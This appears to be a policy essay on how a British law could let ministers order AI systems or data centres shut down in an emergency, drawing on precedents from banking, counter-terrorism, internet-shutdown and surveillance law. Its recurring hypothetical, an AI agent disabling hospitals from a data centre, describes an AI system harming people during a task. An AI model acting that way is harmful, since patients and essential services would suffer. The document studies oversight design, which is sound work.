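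In November 2024 Australia's Parliament extended the government's powers to cover the consequences of an incident. It also removed the requirement that the incident be a cyber-attack, so the government can now issue information and action directions in response to floods, sabotage or a technical failure, such as the one that cut off Optus's customers for most of a day in November 2023. The government must still meet the other conditions, and the Australian Signals Directorate can still intervene only in a cyber incident.

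Parliament made this expansion openly, unlike the growth of section 94, and left the most intrusive power unchanged, but the expansion came within three years. A trigger written closely around one kind of disaster will probably not cover the next, and a government that has just been embarrassed is unlikely to ask for a small correction. Drafters of an AI power might do better to cover the consequences of an attack from the start than to leave a gap that invites a much wider amendment.

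The Australian government has not announced any intervention requests. Perhaps the threat of one makes companies cooperate, no attack has been serious enough, or the conditions deter ministers. Australia's experience so far shows that a government can hold a drastic power over computer systems without using it at the first opportunity, but not how well the safeguards would work against a minister who wanted to abuse that power.

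In the hospital case, Part 3A would work better than NC12. The hospitals are the assets under attack, and the minister can direct other companies in critical sectors, including data storage and processing, so it would not matter whether the data centre's own systems were compromised. Part 3A would be harder to use if the data centre's owner was willing to help, because an action direction requires the company to be "unwilling or unable" to act, and a company that volunteers does not get the immunity that comes with a direction. The owner might have to argue that its contracts made it unable to act. A British version could let a company ask for an order.

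In the pretext case, the minister would struggle to use the law, because the embarrassing service has had no effect on critical infrastructure. The phrase "social stability" is worryingly easy to stretch shortly before an election, but it applies only if the minister first meets the condition about critical infrastructure.

### India's internet shutdowns

India has many of the safeguards a careful drafter would want, and its governments have often ignored them. Under rules made in 2017, only the most senior home affairs official in the national or a state government could normally suspend telecoms services. A less senior official could do so in an urgent case, but the order lapsed unless the senior official confirmed it within 24 hours. The parent Act required a public emergency or a threat to public safety. Every order had to give reasons, and a review committee had to examine it within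 five working days.

The committee consisted of senior civil servants from the same government. It could record that an order was unlawful, but its members had strong reasons not to.

In August 2019 India's government ended the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir and cut off phones and the internet there. Anuradha Bhasin, the executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the shutdown in the Supreme Court because she could not publish her newspaper. In *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India*, decided in January 2020, the court held that the constitution protects speech and trade conducted over the internet. A shutdown must therefore be necessary and proportionate, and it cannot be indefinite. Governments must publish their shutdown orders so that people can challenge them, and a review committee must reassess the orders every seven working days.

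But the court told the authorities to review their own orders instead of restoring the connection itself. They brought the internet back in stages, first at slow speeds and for approved websites. High-speed mobile data returned in February 2021, a year and a half after the shutdown began. In 2020, after the ruling, the national government limited each shutdown order to 15 days, but officials can issue another.

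Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, counted 127 shutdowns in 18 states in the three years after the judgment. Eleven of those states had not published their shutdown orders, although the court required it. Protests accounted for 54 of the shutdowns. Another 37 were meant to stop cheating in exams, which is hard to describe as a public emergency. A parliamentary committee had found in 2021 that the national government did not keep records of shutdowns by the states.

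A short time limit can achieve little if the government can keep issuing new orders, as happened in the Indian state of Manipur. After ethnic violence broke out there in May 2023, the state government cut off mobile internet for most of the rest of the year through successive orders that each lasted only a few days. The first orders had a serious justification because rumours were spreading online during the violence. That justification weakened as months passed and people could not use their banks or find out whether relatives were safe.

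The digital rights group Access Now counted 109 shutdowns in India in 2020, the year of the judgment, 116 in 2023 and 84 in 2024. The totals are imperfect, because an hour in one district can count the same as a month across a state, and India's press makes shutdowns there easier to find than in a closed country. Still, they don't suggest that the ruling soon led to a lasting fall in shutdowns. In November 2024 the government issued rules that write the duty to publish into law.

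Officials could ignore the safeguards because they faced no consequences for doing so. An unpublished order still bound the phone companies, and by the time someone had obtained a copy and found a lawyer, the connection was usually back. Under a stronger rule, an order would be invalid until the government published it, so companies would not have to obey it before then. Where secrecy is essential, an AI law could require the minister to file the order with a court instead. Filing would take minutes, even in the hospital case, and would leave a dated record in the pretext case.

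India's shutdowns also show the harm a crude measure does. An official who wants to stop a rumour or a leaked exam paper from spreading cuts off a whole district, including its hospitals and shops, because blocking the network is easier than finding the culprit. A minister who could only close a data centre would likewise cut off users who had nothing to do with the problem.

### The American "internet kill switch"

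Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934 grants an older and much broader power. The president can close radio stations or let the government take them over after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. The power over wired networks applies only in a state or threat of war involving the United States, and ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. Congress added this power over wired networks in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Lawyers disagree about how far these provisions cover the internet, since no president has tried to use them to shut it down.

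In June 2010 senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed a more limited power. Their Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and impose measures on the operators of critical infrastructure. The measures had to be the least disruptive feasible and would have lasted 30 days at a time. The version that left the committee required Congress's approval to extend them beyond 120 days. The bill became known as the "internet kill switch", a name its opponents gave it.

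The sponsors replied that they wanted to protect networks and that section 706 already gave the president cruder powers. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off almost all of the country's internet during mass protests, which made comparisons with the bill hard to avoid. The senators reintroduced their bill in February, adding an explicit statement that no president or official would have authority "to shut down the Internet". They also let companies go to court to challenge their classification as critical infrastructure.

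The prohibition would have been useful, though it left much open to interpretation. It would have barred a president from switching off the whole internet, but a president might have argued that it did not cover disconnecting one large network.

Congress never passed either version. Section 706 remains in force, so the president still has a broader power than the one opponents objected to.

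## Precedents in financial law

Parliament nationalised the Bank of England in 1946 and gave the Treasury the power to direct it. No chancellor of the exchequer has ever used this power. Section 4 of the *Bank of England Act 1946* allowed the Treasury to give the Bank any directions it thought "necessary in the public interest", after consulting the Governor. The Act does not define the public interest, require an emergency or limit how long a direction lasts. The Treasury does not have to tell Parliament about a direction. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor at the time, said he expected to publish most directions but might keep one secret during a war or a serious international crisis.

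Section 4 also lets the Bank direct commercial banks if the Treasury authorises it. The direction cannot concern a particular customer's affairs, and the bank must have a chance to object first. According to *A balancing act in public ownership* (Hewitt, 2026), the Treasury had also wanted a clause letting the Bank control how much banks held in each type of asset, but the Governor, Lord Catto, talked Dalton out of it. Catto wrote "One step at a time" in his note of their meeting. Eighty years later, Parliament gave ministers a capped version of that power over pension funds.

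Parliament has since narrowed section 4 by removing subjects from it. The Treasury lost the power to direct monetary policy in 1998, the supervision of individual banks and insurers in 2017, and the regulation of clearing houses in 2024.

Parliament replaced the power over monetary policy with a much tighter one. Section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998 (*Part II Monetary Policy*, 1998) lets the Treasury give the Bank directions on monetary policy by order, but only if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. The Treasury must consult the Governor and put the order before Parliament. The order takes effect at once, lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and ends after three months even if they do.

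The 28 days pause while Parliament is dissolved or in a long recess, as they do under the Energy Act 1976, but the three months keep running. However, section 19 does not bar the Treasury from making another order.

The Act does not define "extreme economic circumstances". When Parliament debated the Bill, MPs asked the minister which major economic events of the previous 25 years would have qualified. She thought Britain's forced exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992 would not have, but the Gulf War's effect on oil supplies might have. MPs could usefully ask the sponsors of an AI power the same question about the incidents of 2026.

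### Why chancellors have not used these powers

The political risk of using section 4 explains its disuse better than tight drafting does, because the section had almost no limits. During the financial crisis of 2007–08, the chancellor, Alistair Darling, asked officials whether he could use it to direct the Bank's emergency lending. They advised that it "might be legally possible", but Darling decided that a public row with the Governor, Mervyn King, would be disastrous. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (Salib and Skinner, 2020) quotes Darling's successor, George Osborne, who said that overruling King would have "added to the sense of chaos". Section 4 was so drastic that it was hard to use in the kind of crisis where a chancellor might need it.

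The Treasury has also rarely needed to give a formal order. Until 1998 the chancellor decided interest rates on the Bank's advice, and both sides knew that the Treasury could settle any disagreement under section 4. The power therefore affected the Bank's behaviour without anyone using it.

Hewitt, who works at the Bank, suggests that a formal power of last resort may have helped protect the Bank's independence. Salib and Skinner make a similar argument by comparing Britain with the United States, where the Treasury has no legal power to override the Federal Reserve on monetary policy. Presidents from Lyndon Johnson to Donald Trump have instead pressured the Fed informally. A narrow power that a government must use openly might protect a central bank better than no power.

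Two countries are too few to prove this, and they differ in many other ways. But the argument is relevant to AI. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, no statute governed the request, so there were no legal conditions for making it, no time limit and no way to challenge it in court. A statutory power would help only if ministers stopped making informal requests once they had it. British chancellors before 1998 did not need to stop.

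A broad power also attracts demands to use it. MPs have asked the Treasury to direct the Bank to publish its governors' salaries and to make the Governor give evidence about the collapse of Barings, a merchant bank. In 1953 an MP wanted the Treasury to speed up the printing of new banknotes so that the Queen's portrait would appear on them in time for her coronation. Salib and Skinner found much less pressure of this kind over the Treasury's narrower powers, because a chancellor can reply that the law does not allow what MPs ask. A minister with a power to restrict AI "in the public interest" would probably face such demands whenever a chatbot caused offence.

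The risk of political damage that protected the Bank might not protect an AI company. Financial markets would react to a direction to the Bank within minutes, and the Governor could respond to the chancellor in front of MPs. A small developer that received a secret order would have neither advantage.

After the crisis, Parliament tried to create a power that a chancellor could use without causing panic. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, the Treasury can direct the Bank if the Bank has formally warned of a material risk to public funds and the Treasury is satisfied that a direction is necessary to deal with a serious threat to financial stability. It can also direct the Bank if it has already committed public money to dealing with such a threat. Directions can cover only emergency lending and the Bank's powers over failing banks.

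The Treasury must normally put a direction under the 2012 Act before Parliament as soon as practicable. If it needs to keep one secret, it has agreed to tell the chairs of two Commons committees immediately and in confidence. The Treasury Committee had wanted the chancellor to have a general power in a crisis, because nobody could predict which tools the next crisis would require. Parliament preferred the Bank's proposal for a closed list, but it also expressly preserved the older power in section 4, which a chancellor could still try to use if the new power proved too narrow.

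### How the authorities take over a failing bank

The authorities do use their powers under the Banking Act 2009. After a run on the mortgage lender Northern Rock in 2007, Parliament rushed through temporary powers to take over banks. These lapsed after a year, so the government had to produce a permanent law by then, whereas the steel Act of 2025 set ministers no such deadline. The new banking Act received Royal Assent on 12 February 2009, according to HM Treasury's *Banking Act 2009 Explanatory Notes*, and its main conditions came into force nine days later, just as the temporary powers were running out.

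The Act created a "resolution" regime, which lets the authorities deal with a failing bank while its customers keep access to their money. *Exercise of powers* sets out four conditions:

| Condition | Who decides | Who must give a view first |
|---|---|---|
| The bank is failing or likely to fail | Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks | Bank of England |
| Nothing else is reasonably likely to prevent the failure, given the time available | Bank of England | PRA, Financial Conduct Authority and Treasury |
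| Using the power is necessary in the public interest to advance at least one of the regime's objectives | Bank of England | PRA, Financial Conduct Authority and Treasury |
| Winding up the bank would not meet those objectives as well | Bank of England | PRA, Financial Conduct Authority and Treasury |

The first condition depends largely on facts that an accountant could check. A bank is failing if, for example, it owes more than it owns, cannot pay its debts or will soon be in either position. It also counts as failing if it is still operating only because of special help from the Treasury or the Bank of England.

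The second condition is a last-resort rule that takes account of time. The Bank must judge whether any rescue is likely to work soon enough, but it does not have to wait while shareholders try every possible one. NC12 could borrow this wording, which would not delay a minister in the hospital case.

Under the original *Banking Act 2009*, a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority, decided whether a bank met all the conditions. The present division is not complete, because the Prudential Regulation Authority is now part of the Bank of England, though the Bank must keep its supervision of banks operationally separate from its resolution work.

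Once a bank meets the conditions, the authorities have five options. They can sell it to a private buyer, move its business to a temporary "bridge bank", transfer assets to a separate company to manage, make investors and creditors absorb the losses, or nationalise the bank temporarily. The Bank of England's *Statement on Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) explains that the authorities choose among them at the time.

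The Act does not rank all five, but its conditions create a rough order. Ordinary insolvency comes first, because the Bank cannot use the special options if insolvency would serve the objectives equally well. Nationalisation comes last, because only the Treasury can order it, and only to deal with a serious threat to the financial system or to protect the public interest after public money has gone into the failing bank. The Bank's officials can arrange a private sale or a bridge bank on their own authority, but they need approval from Treasury ministers if the Treasury has provided financial assistance to counter such a threat.

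### The sale of Silicon Valley Bank UK

The Bank used these powers on SVB UK in March 2023, when its parent, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in California. SVB UK served mainly technology and life sciences companies. The Bank of England's *Report under section 79A of the Banking Act 2009* (2024) records that SVB UK's deposits fell from £9.6 billion on Thursday 9 March to £6.7 billion on Friday, and its cash from £2.6 billion to £335 million.

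SVB UK had met every withdrawal request, and its assets still exceeded its liabilities by £1.4 billion. But it depended on its parent for technology, including payment systems. At about 5 p.m. British time on Friday, the American authorities announced that they had closed the parent. At 11 p.m. the Bank of England said it intended to put SVB UK into insolvency unless meaningful new information emerged.

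Several potential buyers then came forward, but HSBC was the only credible bidder and the only one that did not ask for public support. At 7 a.m. on Monday, 56 hours after announcing the insolvency plan, the Bank said it had sold SVB UK to HSBC for £1. Customers kept access to their accounts, and deposits above the insured limit were safe.

The compensation test is whether the bank's owners and creditors lost more than they would have lost in insolvency. The Bank had no time to appoint an independent valuer over the weekend, so it made its own estimate. An independent valuer later confirmed that holders of the £355 million in capital instruments the Bank had written off would have recovered nothing in an insolvency. The American parent had owned all of these instruments and the shares.

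Insolvency was a fair comparison for judging the £1 price, because there was no other credible buyer by Monday. The £1.4 billion of net assets was a book value, and a liquidator would have had to sell the loans and bonds at large discounts. The provisional gain of about $1.5 billion that HSBC reported on the purchase therefore makes the price look like more of a bargain than it was.

The government also changed the law to make the sale possible. "Ring-fencing" rules separate ordinary people's deposits from riskier banking, and HSBC made an exemption for SVB UK a condition of its offer. Ministers used a power in the Banking Act to grant the exemption and later removed its time limit. They barred HSBC from exploiting it to move existing business into SVB UK. Even so, the law sets strict conditions for taking over a bank but also includes a broad power to rewrite banking law, through which a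 company with a strong bargaining position obtained a lasting exception.

The Bank of England had to report to the chancellor on its use of the transfer power. In *Silicon Valley Bank UK*, Siddiq (2024) informed Parliament of the report on 6 November 2024, almost 20 months after the bank was sold. A report that late can help officials prepare for the next failure, but it would not restrain a minister who used such a power on a pretext.

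### Dividing the decision over an AI system

An AI law could similarly separate finding the facts from deciding what to do. The AI Security Institute would answer the technical questions, and the minister could act only if its answers met the conditions.

| Question | Who answers | The hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Is an AI system disabling an essential service, or about to? | AI Security Institute | It checks the hospitals' logs and traces the agent to the data centre |
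| Is anyone else likely to stop the system in time? | AI Security Institute | It checks the developer's assurances against what the agent is doing |
| Is an order necessary in the public interest? | Minister | The minister weighs the danger to patients against the disruption to other customers |
| Which is the mildest measure likely to work? | Minister, on the institute's advice | The minister orders the data centre to isolate the agent's machines |

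In the pretext case, the institute would have to certify that a service embarrassing the government was also disabling hospitals or power supplies. A minister might press officials to certify this falsely, but they could refuse. If they complied, a court could test the certificate's specific technical claim more easily than it could judge a minister's general opinion about security.

The institute, a government body that relies on developers' cooperation, is not yet suited to this role. Parliament would have to give it a statutory duty to make these findings and bar ministers from directing them, as it did for the PRA when it narrowed section 4. The institute's head would also need protection from dismissal for making unwelcome findings.

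Information is a harder problem, because the Bank had daily figures for SVB UK's deposits and cash, while the institute might first hear of an AI agent when a hospital telephoned. The institute would need a right to obtain logs from data centres immediately, and probably staff on call at night. It would also have less time, with six hours in the hospital case compared with the weekend the Bank had to find a buyer.

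If the minister needed the institute's approval, the power would go unused whenever the institute could not reach a conclusion in time. The provisional valuation of SVB UK suggests a solution. Parliament could let the minister act alone if the institute had not answered within, say, two hours, but only to isolate a system and only until the institute completed its assessment. The minister could not use this exception to overrule a finding that there was no emergency.

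Parliament could go further and let the institute itself order isolation, while reserving the closure of a whole data centre for the minister. This would follow the Banking Act more closely and make it harder for a minister to target a critic. But unelected officials could then take a service offline, and voters could not remove them for a mistake.

The compensation test could also carry over. An independent valuer would compare what a company lost with what it would have lost if the minister had done nothing. Payment firms that the agent was not threatening would recover their full losses. A company whose systems the agent was about to destroy would recover little, because the order had not made it worse off. Compensation would be high if the emergency turned out to be false, so the Treasury would have a reason to question a weak case before the minister acted.

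### Landsbanki and the anti-terrorism Act

In 2008 the British government used an anti-terrorism law against the Icelandic bank Landsbanki, a well-known example of an emergency power applied in an unexpected setting. Landsbanki had about 300,000 British customers, most of whom had opened online savings accounts under the brand name Icesave. The bank collapsed on 7 October. The next morning the Treasury made an order under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 to freeze its assets in Britain, and the order took effect ten minutes later.

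No one in government was alleging terrorism. Ministers feared that money would leave for Iceland before British savers could claim it. The Icelandic authorities were moving to protect domestic savers. The government also used the temporary banking law of 2008 that day to transfer deposits from two British subsidiaries of Icelandic banks. That law's transfer powers did not cover Icesave, because it was a branch of a foreign company and not a British subsidiary.

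Despite its title, the 2001 Act allows freezing orders on grounds other than terrorism. Under Part 2, the Treasury can make one if it reasonably believes that someone has taken, or is likely to take, "action to the detriment of the United Kingdom's economy (or part of it)". A threat to the life or property of British nationals or residents also qualifies. The person responsible must be a foreign government or someone resident abroad. Part 2 replaced a power in a 1964 Act that also covered harm to the economy, so ministers did not invent the economic ground in 2008.

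Parliament set some firm limits on these orders. Each lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after two years in any case. Both Houses approved the Landsbanki order, and the Treasury revoked it in June 2009. But Part 2 does not specify how serious the economic harm must be, and "part of" the economy could mean a single industry.

The order was probably lawful, and the government had a serious reason for it. But the public associated the Act with the September 11 attacks, so using it against a bank in a friendly country was political overreach. For a time, the Treasury's website listed Landsbanki alongside al-Qaeda and the Taliban. More than 80,000 people signed an Icelandic petition protesting that Icelanders were not terrorists. A separate law on foreign banks' branches could have protected British savers without linking the bank to terrorism.

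Part 2 remained available for other purposes, and in 2016 the Treasury used it against the two men whom a public inquiry had found responsible for killing Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, in London. A drafter who wants an AI power to apply only to catastrophes must write that limit into the trigger, because neither an Act's title nor the crisis that prompted it will rule out other uses.

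### The order against Bank Mellat

In October 2009, a year after the Landsbanki order, the Treasury used another counter-terrorism law to order British financial firms to stop all business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, and with Iran's state shipping line. Schedule 7 to the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 allows such directions if, among other grounds, the Treasury reasonably believes that a country's development of nuclear weapons poses a significant risk to Britain's national interests.

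Bank Mellat had provided services to a company connected with Iran's nuclear programme, but said it had ended the relationship after the United Nations imposed sanctions on that company. The Treasury argued that the bank could still finance nuclear purchases, perhaps without knowing it. The High Court ruled for the Treasury in 2010, as did the Court of Appeal in 2011. In June 2013, the Supreme Court quashed the Treasury's direction on two grounds in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)*.

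The judges held by five votes to four that the Treasury had no adequate reason for singling out Bank Mellat. Any Iranian bank with access to London could have financed the same purchases, and the Treasury had left others free to trade. Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, called the direction "irrational in its incidence" and disproportionate to anything it could achieve. The four dissenters thought the Treasury could reasonably expect to obstruct Iran's programme by excluding one important bank, even if others remained.

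The court also held, by six votes to three, that the Treasury should have given Bank Mellat notice and a chance to respond before making the direction. The order named a particular company and could cause it severe losses, and the court did not accept that a warning would have defeated the order's purpose. The dissenters considered the statute's safeguards sufficient because Parliament had to approve the order and the bank could challenge it afterwards.

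The majority was right on the first ground, because the Act required the measures to be proportionate and the Treasury's explanation applied equally to banks it had not acted against. The same reasoning would help an AI developer that received an order over a flaw its rivals' models shared. A minister could answer that argument by showing that only that developer's model was attacking hospitals, or that its rivals' models were much harder to misuse.

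The hospital case is different on the second ground because giving advance notice could lead to deaths. The minister could telephone the data centre while officials prepared the order, then hold a full hearing the next day. In the pretext case, a company with even an hour's notice could point out that none of its systems was connected to the supposed threat.

Bank Mellat's victory came too late to reverse much of the damage. The direction could last only a year, so it had expired long before the Supreme Court ruled. EU sanctions had also restricted the bank from July 2010, which made it harder to tell how much of its loss the Treasury had caused. The bank sought damages that press reports put at about £1.3 billion, and the case settled on confidential terms in June 2019, almost ten years after the direction was made. The prospect of such a claim may make officials more careful, but a minister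 could easily have left office before it is resolved.

### The power over regulators that ministers abandoned

The government introduced a Financial Services and Markets Bill in July 2022 and said it would add an "intervention power". This was meant to let the Treasury overrule financial regulators, even when there was no crisis, by directing them to make, change or withdraw rules in the public interest.

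Ministers argued that the regulators were gaining responsibility for many rules that had come from the EU before Brexit. Elected politicians had helped make those rules, and the government wanted politicians to keep the last word on matters of major public importance. The Treasury was also frustrated that the PRA was more cautious than ministers about relaxing capital rules for insurers.

The Bank of England's leaders objected strongly. Andrew Bailey, the Governor, defended the regulators' independence, and Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, argued that the power would damage Britain's competitiveness by weakening its credibility abroad. Other critics expected financial firms to lobby ministers whenever a regulator refused their requests. Parliament could still have questioned the minister, but investors could no longer have assumed that a technical decision would stand if the political mood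 changed.

Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, dropped the plan to put the power in the Bill in November 2022. The objections were convincing because the power would have applied to ordinary rule-making, where ministers had time to persuade a regulator or ask Parliament to change the law. Section 19, by contrast, can be used only in extreme circumstances, and an order made under it expires after three months.

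The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury require a regulator to review its rules, but the regulator decides whether to change them. An AI law could similarly let a minister who doubts a finding by the AI Security Institute require the institute to review it within an hour, but the institute would decide whether to change it.

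## Control by the courts

Bank Mellat won its case in the Supreme Court more than two years after the Treasury's order against it had expired. Courts can act much faster, depending on what Parliament asks them to do. An Act can require a judge to approve an order before it takes effect, leave companies to seek judicial review afterwards, or give them a merits appeal.

| Design | What the judge asks | How fast it can work | What the judge can undo |
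|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior approval** | Whatever the Act specifies, usually whether the order is lawful, necessary and proportionate | Within an hour or so, if a judge is on call | Everything, because a rejected order never takes effect |
| **Judicial review** | Whether the minister acted lawfully, fairly and rationally | Hours for a temporary suspension, but usually months for a full judgment | The order itself, but rarely the losses it has caused |
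| **Merits appeal** | Whether the order was the right decision | Usually months, unless Parliament sets a deadline | The order, which the judge can replace with a different one |

Judicial review can be quick if a judge is willing to step in before the full hearing. The High Court has a duty judge outside office hours, who can suspend an order until the court has time to consider it properly. Full cases are occasionally quick too. In 2019, 27 days after the Queen approved Boris Johnson's suspension of Parliament, the Supreme Court ruled it unlawful, and MPs returned the next day. But that case involved no secret evidence and few disputed facts.

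Courts also keep sitting during an election campaign, when Parliament cannot. In the pretext case, a judge may be the only person outside the government with the authority to stop the minister before polling day.

### What judicial review tests

In 1984 the Law Lords heard a challenge to Margaret Thatcher's ban on trade unions at GCHQ. In his judgment, Lord Diplock sorted the grounds of judicial review into illegality, irrationality and procedural impropriety, and lawyers still use his list.

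A minister acts illegally by misreading the Act or by using a power for a purpose Parliament did not intend. In *Padfield* (1968), a minister refused to refer dairy farmers' complaints about milk prices to a committee, partly because he might then have felt obliged to act on its findings. The Law Lords held that he could not use his discretion to defeat the Act's purpose. A decision is irrational if no sensible minister could have reached it. Procedural impropriety covers skipping a step the Act requires or denying the affected company a fair hearing.

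Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a judge must also consider whether any interference with a right in the European Convention on Human Rights is proportionate. Companies can rely on several of these rights, including freedom of expression, which would help a company if a minister silenced its AI service for embarrassing the government.

In the pretext case, the company would naturally argue improper purpose, but it would have to prove it. The government has a duty of candour, so it must tell the court the relevant facts even when they are unhelpful to its case. However, judges in these cases mostly work from written statements and rarely let lawyers question witnesses. If the minister had been careful about what went into emails, the company might find little evidence.

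This is why the wording of the trigger matters so much. If the Act applies when the minister "considers" that there is a risk, the minister must genuinely hold that opinion and have made reasonable enquiries. Even this test can constrain a minister. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, an education secretary could overrule a council if he was "satisfied" that it was behaving unreasonably, and the Law Lords ruled against him because he had no proper basis for thinking so. If the Act instead requires "reasonable grounds to believe" that there is a risk, the judge can go further and decide whether the evidence would persuade a reasonable person.

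In the hospital case, the minister would pass either test because the hospitals' logs show the attack. In the pretext case, the minister could meet a "considers" test by producing a short assessment concluding that hostile states could exploit the embarrassing service, and a judge would find it hard to call that irrational. Under NC12's test, the minister would have to point to a compromised network.

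A company that proves only a procedural error may still get no remedy. Since 2015 the court has normally had to refuse one if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. A minister who failed to consult the company could argue that nothing the company could have said would have changed the order.

### Why judges defer on national security

The government won the GCHQ case. The Law Lords thought Thatcher should ordinarily have consulted the staff before banning their unions, but accepted that consultation might have provoked strikes that disrupted intelligence work. They still required evidence that national security was the reason she had not consulted them.

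Lord Hoffmann gave the best-known defence of this deference in *Rehman*, a 2001 deportation case. He reasoned that ministers have access to special information and expertise, and that the public can remove them if they get a security decision badly wrong. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2021 in the case of Shamima Begum, whom the government had stripped of her citizenship after she joined Islamic State as a teenager. It held that the Court of Appeal was wrong to substitute its own view of the security risk for the home secretary's.

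But deference has limits. In 2004 the Law Lords ruled against the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, the same Act that ministers later used against Landsbanki. Nearly all the judges accepted the government's claim that there was an emergency. They ruled against the detentions because the government had not shown why it needed to lock up foreigners when it left British suspects with the same alleged links at liberty. A court might similarly defer to a minister on whether an AI emergency exists but still question why the minister closed a whole data centre.

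The closest commercial precedents come from the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block or unwind company takeovers. Its test is stricter than the one for vendor-related directions. To make a final order, a minister must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that the takeover has created or would create a security risk, and must "reasonably" consider the order necessary and proportionate.

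In December 2022 ministers used the Act to make LetterOne, an investment group with Russian founders, sell the broadband company Upp. A LetterOne subsidiary, L1T FM Holdings, argued that the forced sale was disproportionate and the process unfair. The High Court dismissed the claim in November 2024, giving ministers considerable latitude in judging the security risk. By then Upp had belonged to Virgin Media O2 for more than a year, so a victory would not have returned the company to LetterOne.

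Another company, the Chinese-owned FTDI Holding, tried to avoid that problem. After it was ordered in November 2024 to sell its 80% stake in a Glasgow chip designer, it asked the High Court to suspend the order until its case had been heard. The court refused. When deciding whether to suspend an order, a judge weighs the harm of waiting against the harm of going ahead, and a company's financial loss seldom outweighs a minister's warning about national security.

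These cases are discouraging for an AI company, but they concerned predictions. A judge is badly placed to forecast whether a hostile state will exploit a broadband network. Lord Hoffmann's argument from expertise is much weaker when a judge must decide whether an AI agent is attacking a hospital from a particular building today, because that is a question of fact and an engineer can quickly explain the answer. His argument from accountability fails in the pretext case, where the minister is abusing the power to influence the vote that is supposed to hold him to account.

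### Evidence the company cannot answer

In either hypothetical case, the minister might say that the evidence is too sensitive to disclose. The Justice and Security Act 2013 lets the government ask a civil court for a closed hearing, which excludes the company and its lawyers. A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, represents the company's interests instead. After reading the secret material, the advocate normally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the company.

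The advocate can point out contradictions and argue that the government should disclose more, but cannot ask the company for its explanation. Suppose a secret report attributes the hospital attack to the embarrassing AI service because of a distinctive pattern in the attacker's code. The developer might know at once that someone else's free model produces the same pattern. The advocate probably would not know that, and could not describe the pattern to the company to find out.

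In 2009 the Law Lords held that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions. Two years later the Supreme Court decided that this minimum does not apply to every kind of case, and allowed the Home Office to withhold more from an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. A company fighting a shutdown might therefore get less information than a terrorism suspect.

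Governments can also overstate the need for secrecy. In the Bank Mellat litigation, the Treasury persuaded the Supreme Court to hold its first closed hearing so that the judges could read a secret judgment, but nothing in that judgment affected their decision.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because revealing how GCHQ traced an attack could help the attackers. But a company can answer the central allegation without knowing the method. An AI law could require the minister to tell the operator, in every case, which system is the target, which service it is harming and when the harm began. An attacker would already know these facts, so disclosing them would give little away. In the pretext case, the same facts would let the company show that the supposed victim had suffered no attack.

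### The double lock

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who wants to intercept someone's messages must decide that a warrant is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the warrant before it takes effect. The Act tells commissioners to apply the principles of judicial review, so they check the minister's reasoning rather than make the decision themselves. If a commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system, to reconsider.

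In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant before a commissioner has approved it. A commissioner must then approve or refuse it by the end of the third working day after it was issued. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it has collected.

Commissioners usually refuse well under 1% of warrant applications, according to the annual reports of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. Critics say this shows that approval is a formality. The agencies' defenders reply that officials prepare applications more carefully because a judge will read them, and drop the weak ones. The figures fit both explanations, but they make it unlikely that the lock would often stop a minister from acting in a real emergency.

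The double lock suits the hospital case well. A commissioner on call could read a two-page application and question an engineer by telephone within half an hour. If no one answered, the minister could use an urgent procedure.

In the pretext case, that urgent procedure is a serious weakness. British general elections take place on Thursdays. A minister who issued an urgent order on the Friday before the vote would not need a commissioner's decision until the following Wednesday night, hours before the polls opened. An order issued on Monday could last until polling day. An AI law should therefore set the deadline in hours, including weekends, and perhaps allow the commissioner 24 hours. There is no operational reason to allow longer, because the minister would already have the evidence.

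Surveillance judges hear only the government because the target must not know about the warrant. But an operator will notice a shutdown immediately, so the judge could approve the order in the operator's absence and hear its objections the same evening. That would remove the biggest defect of prior approval, which is that no one at the hearing has a reason to contradict the minister.

The judge would also need independent technical help. The 2016 Act provides for a Technology Advisory Panel to advise the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and ministers on changing technology. A version for AI emergencies would have to include engineers on call at night.

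### The order served on Apple

Apple's dispute with the Home Office tested the double lock on an order affecting millions of people. According to press reports, the Home Office served Apple in January 2025 with a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts users' cloud storage so that Apple cannot read it, and reportedly covered customers worldwide.

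A Judicial Commissioner must approve a notice of this kind, and the company must keep it secret. The public learned of this one from a leak to the *Washington Post*. Apple could not confirm that the notice existed, but in February it stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. It said that it had never built a back door and never would.

Apple also challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which held a hearing in March without naming the parties. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April, holding that publishing the bare details would not damage national security. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty brought their own challenge. The tribunal later agreed to consider the arguments on "assumed facts", which would let it rule on the law without the government admitting that the notice existed.

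In August 2025, while the litigation was still under way, Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand after months of pressure from Washington. In October the press reported that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, limited to British users' data. The British government's policy is to neither confirm nor deny such notices.

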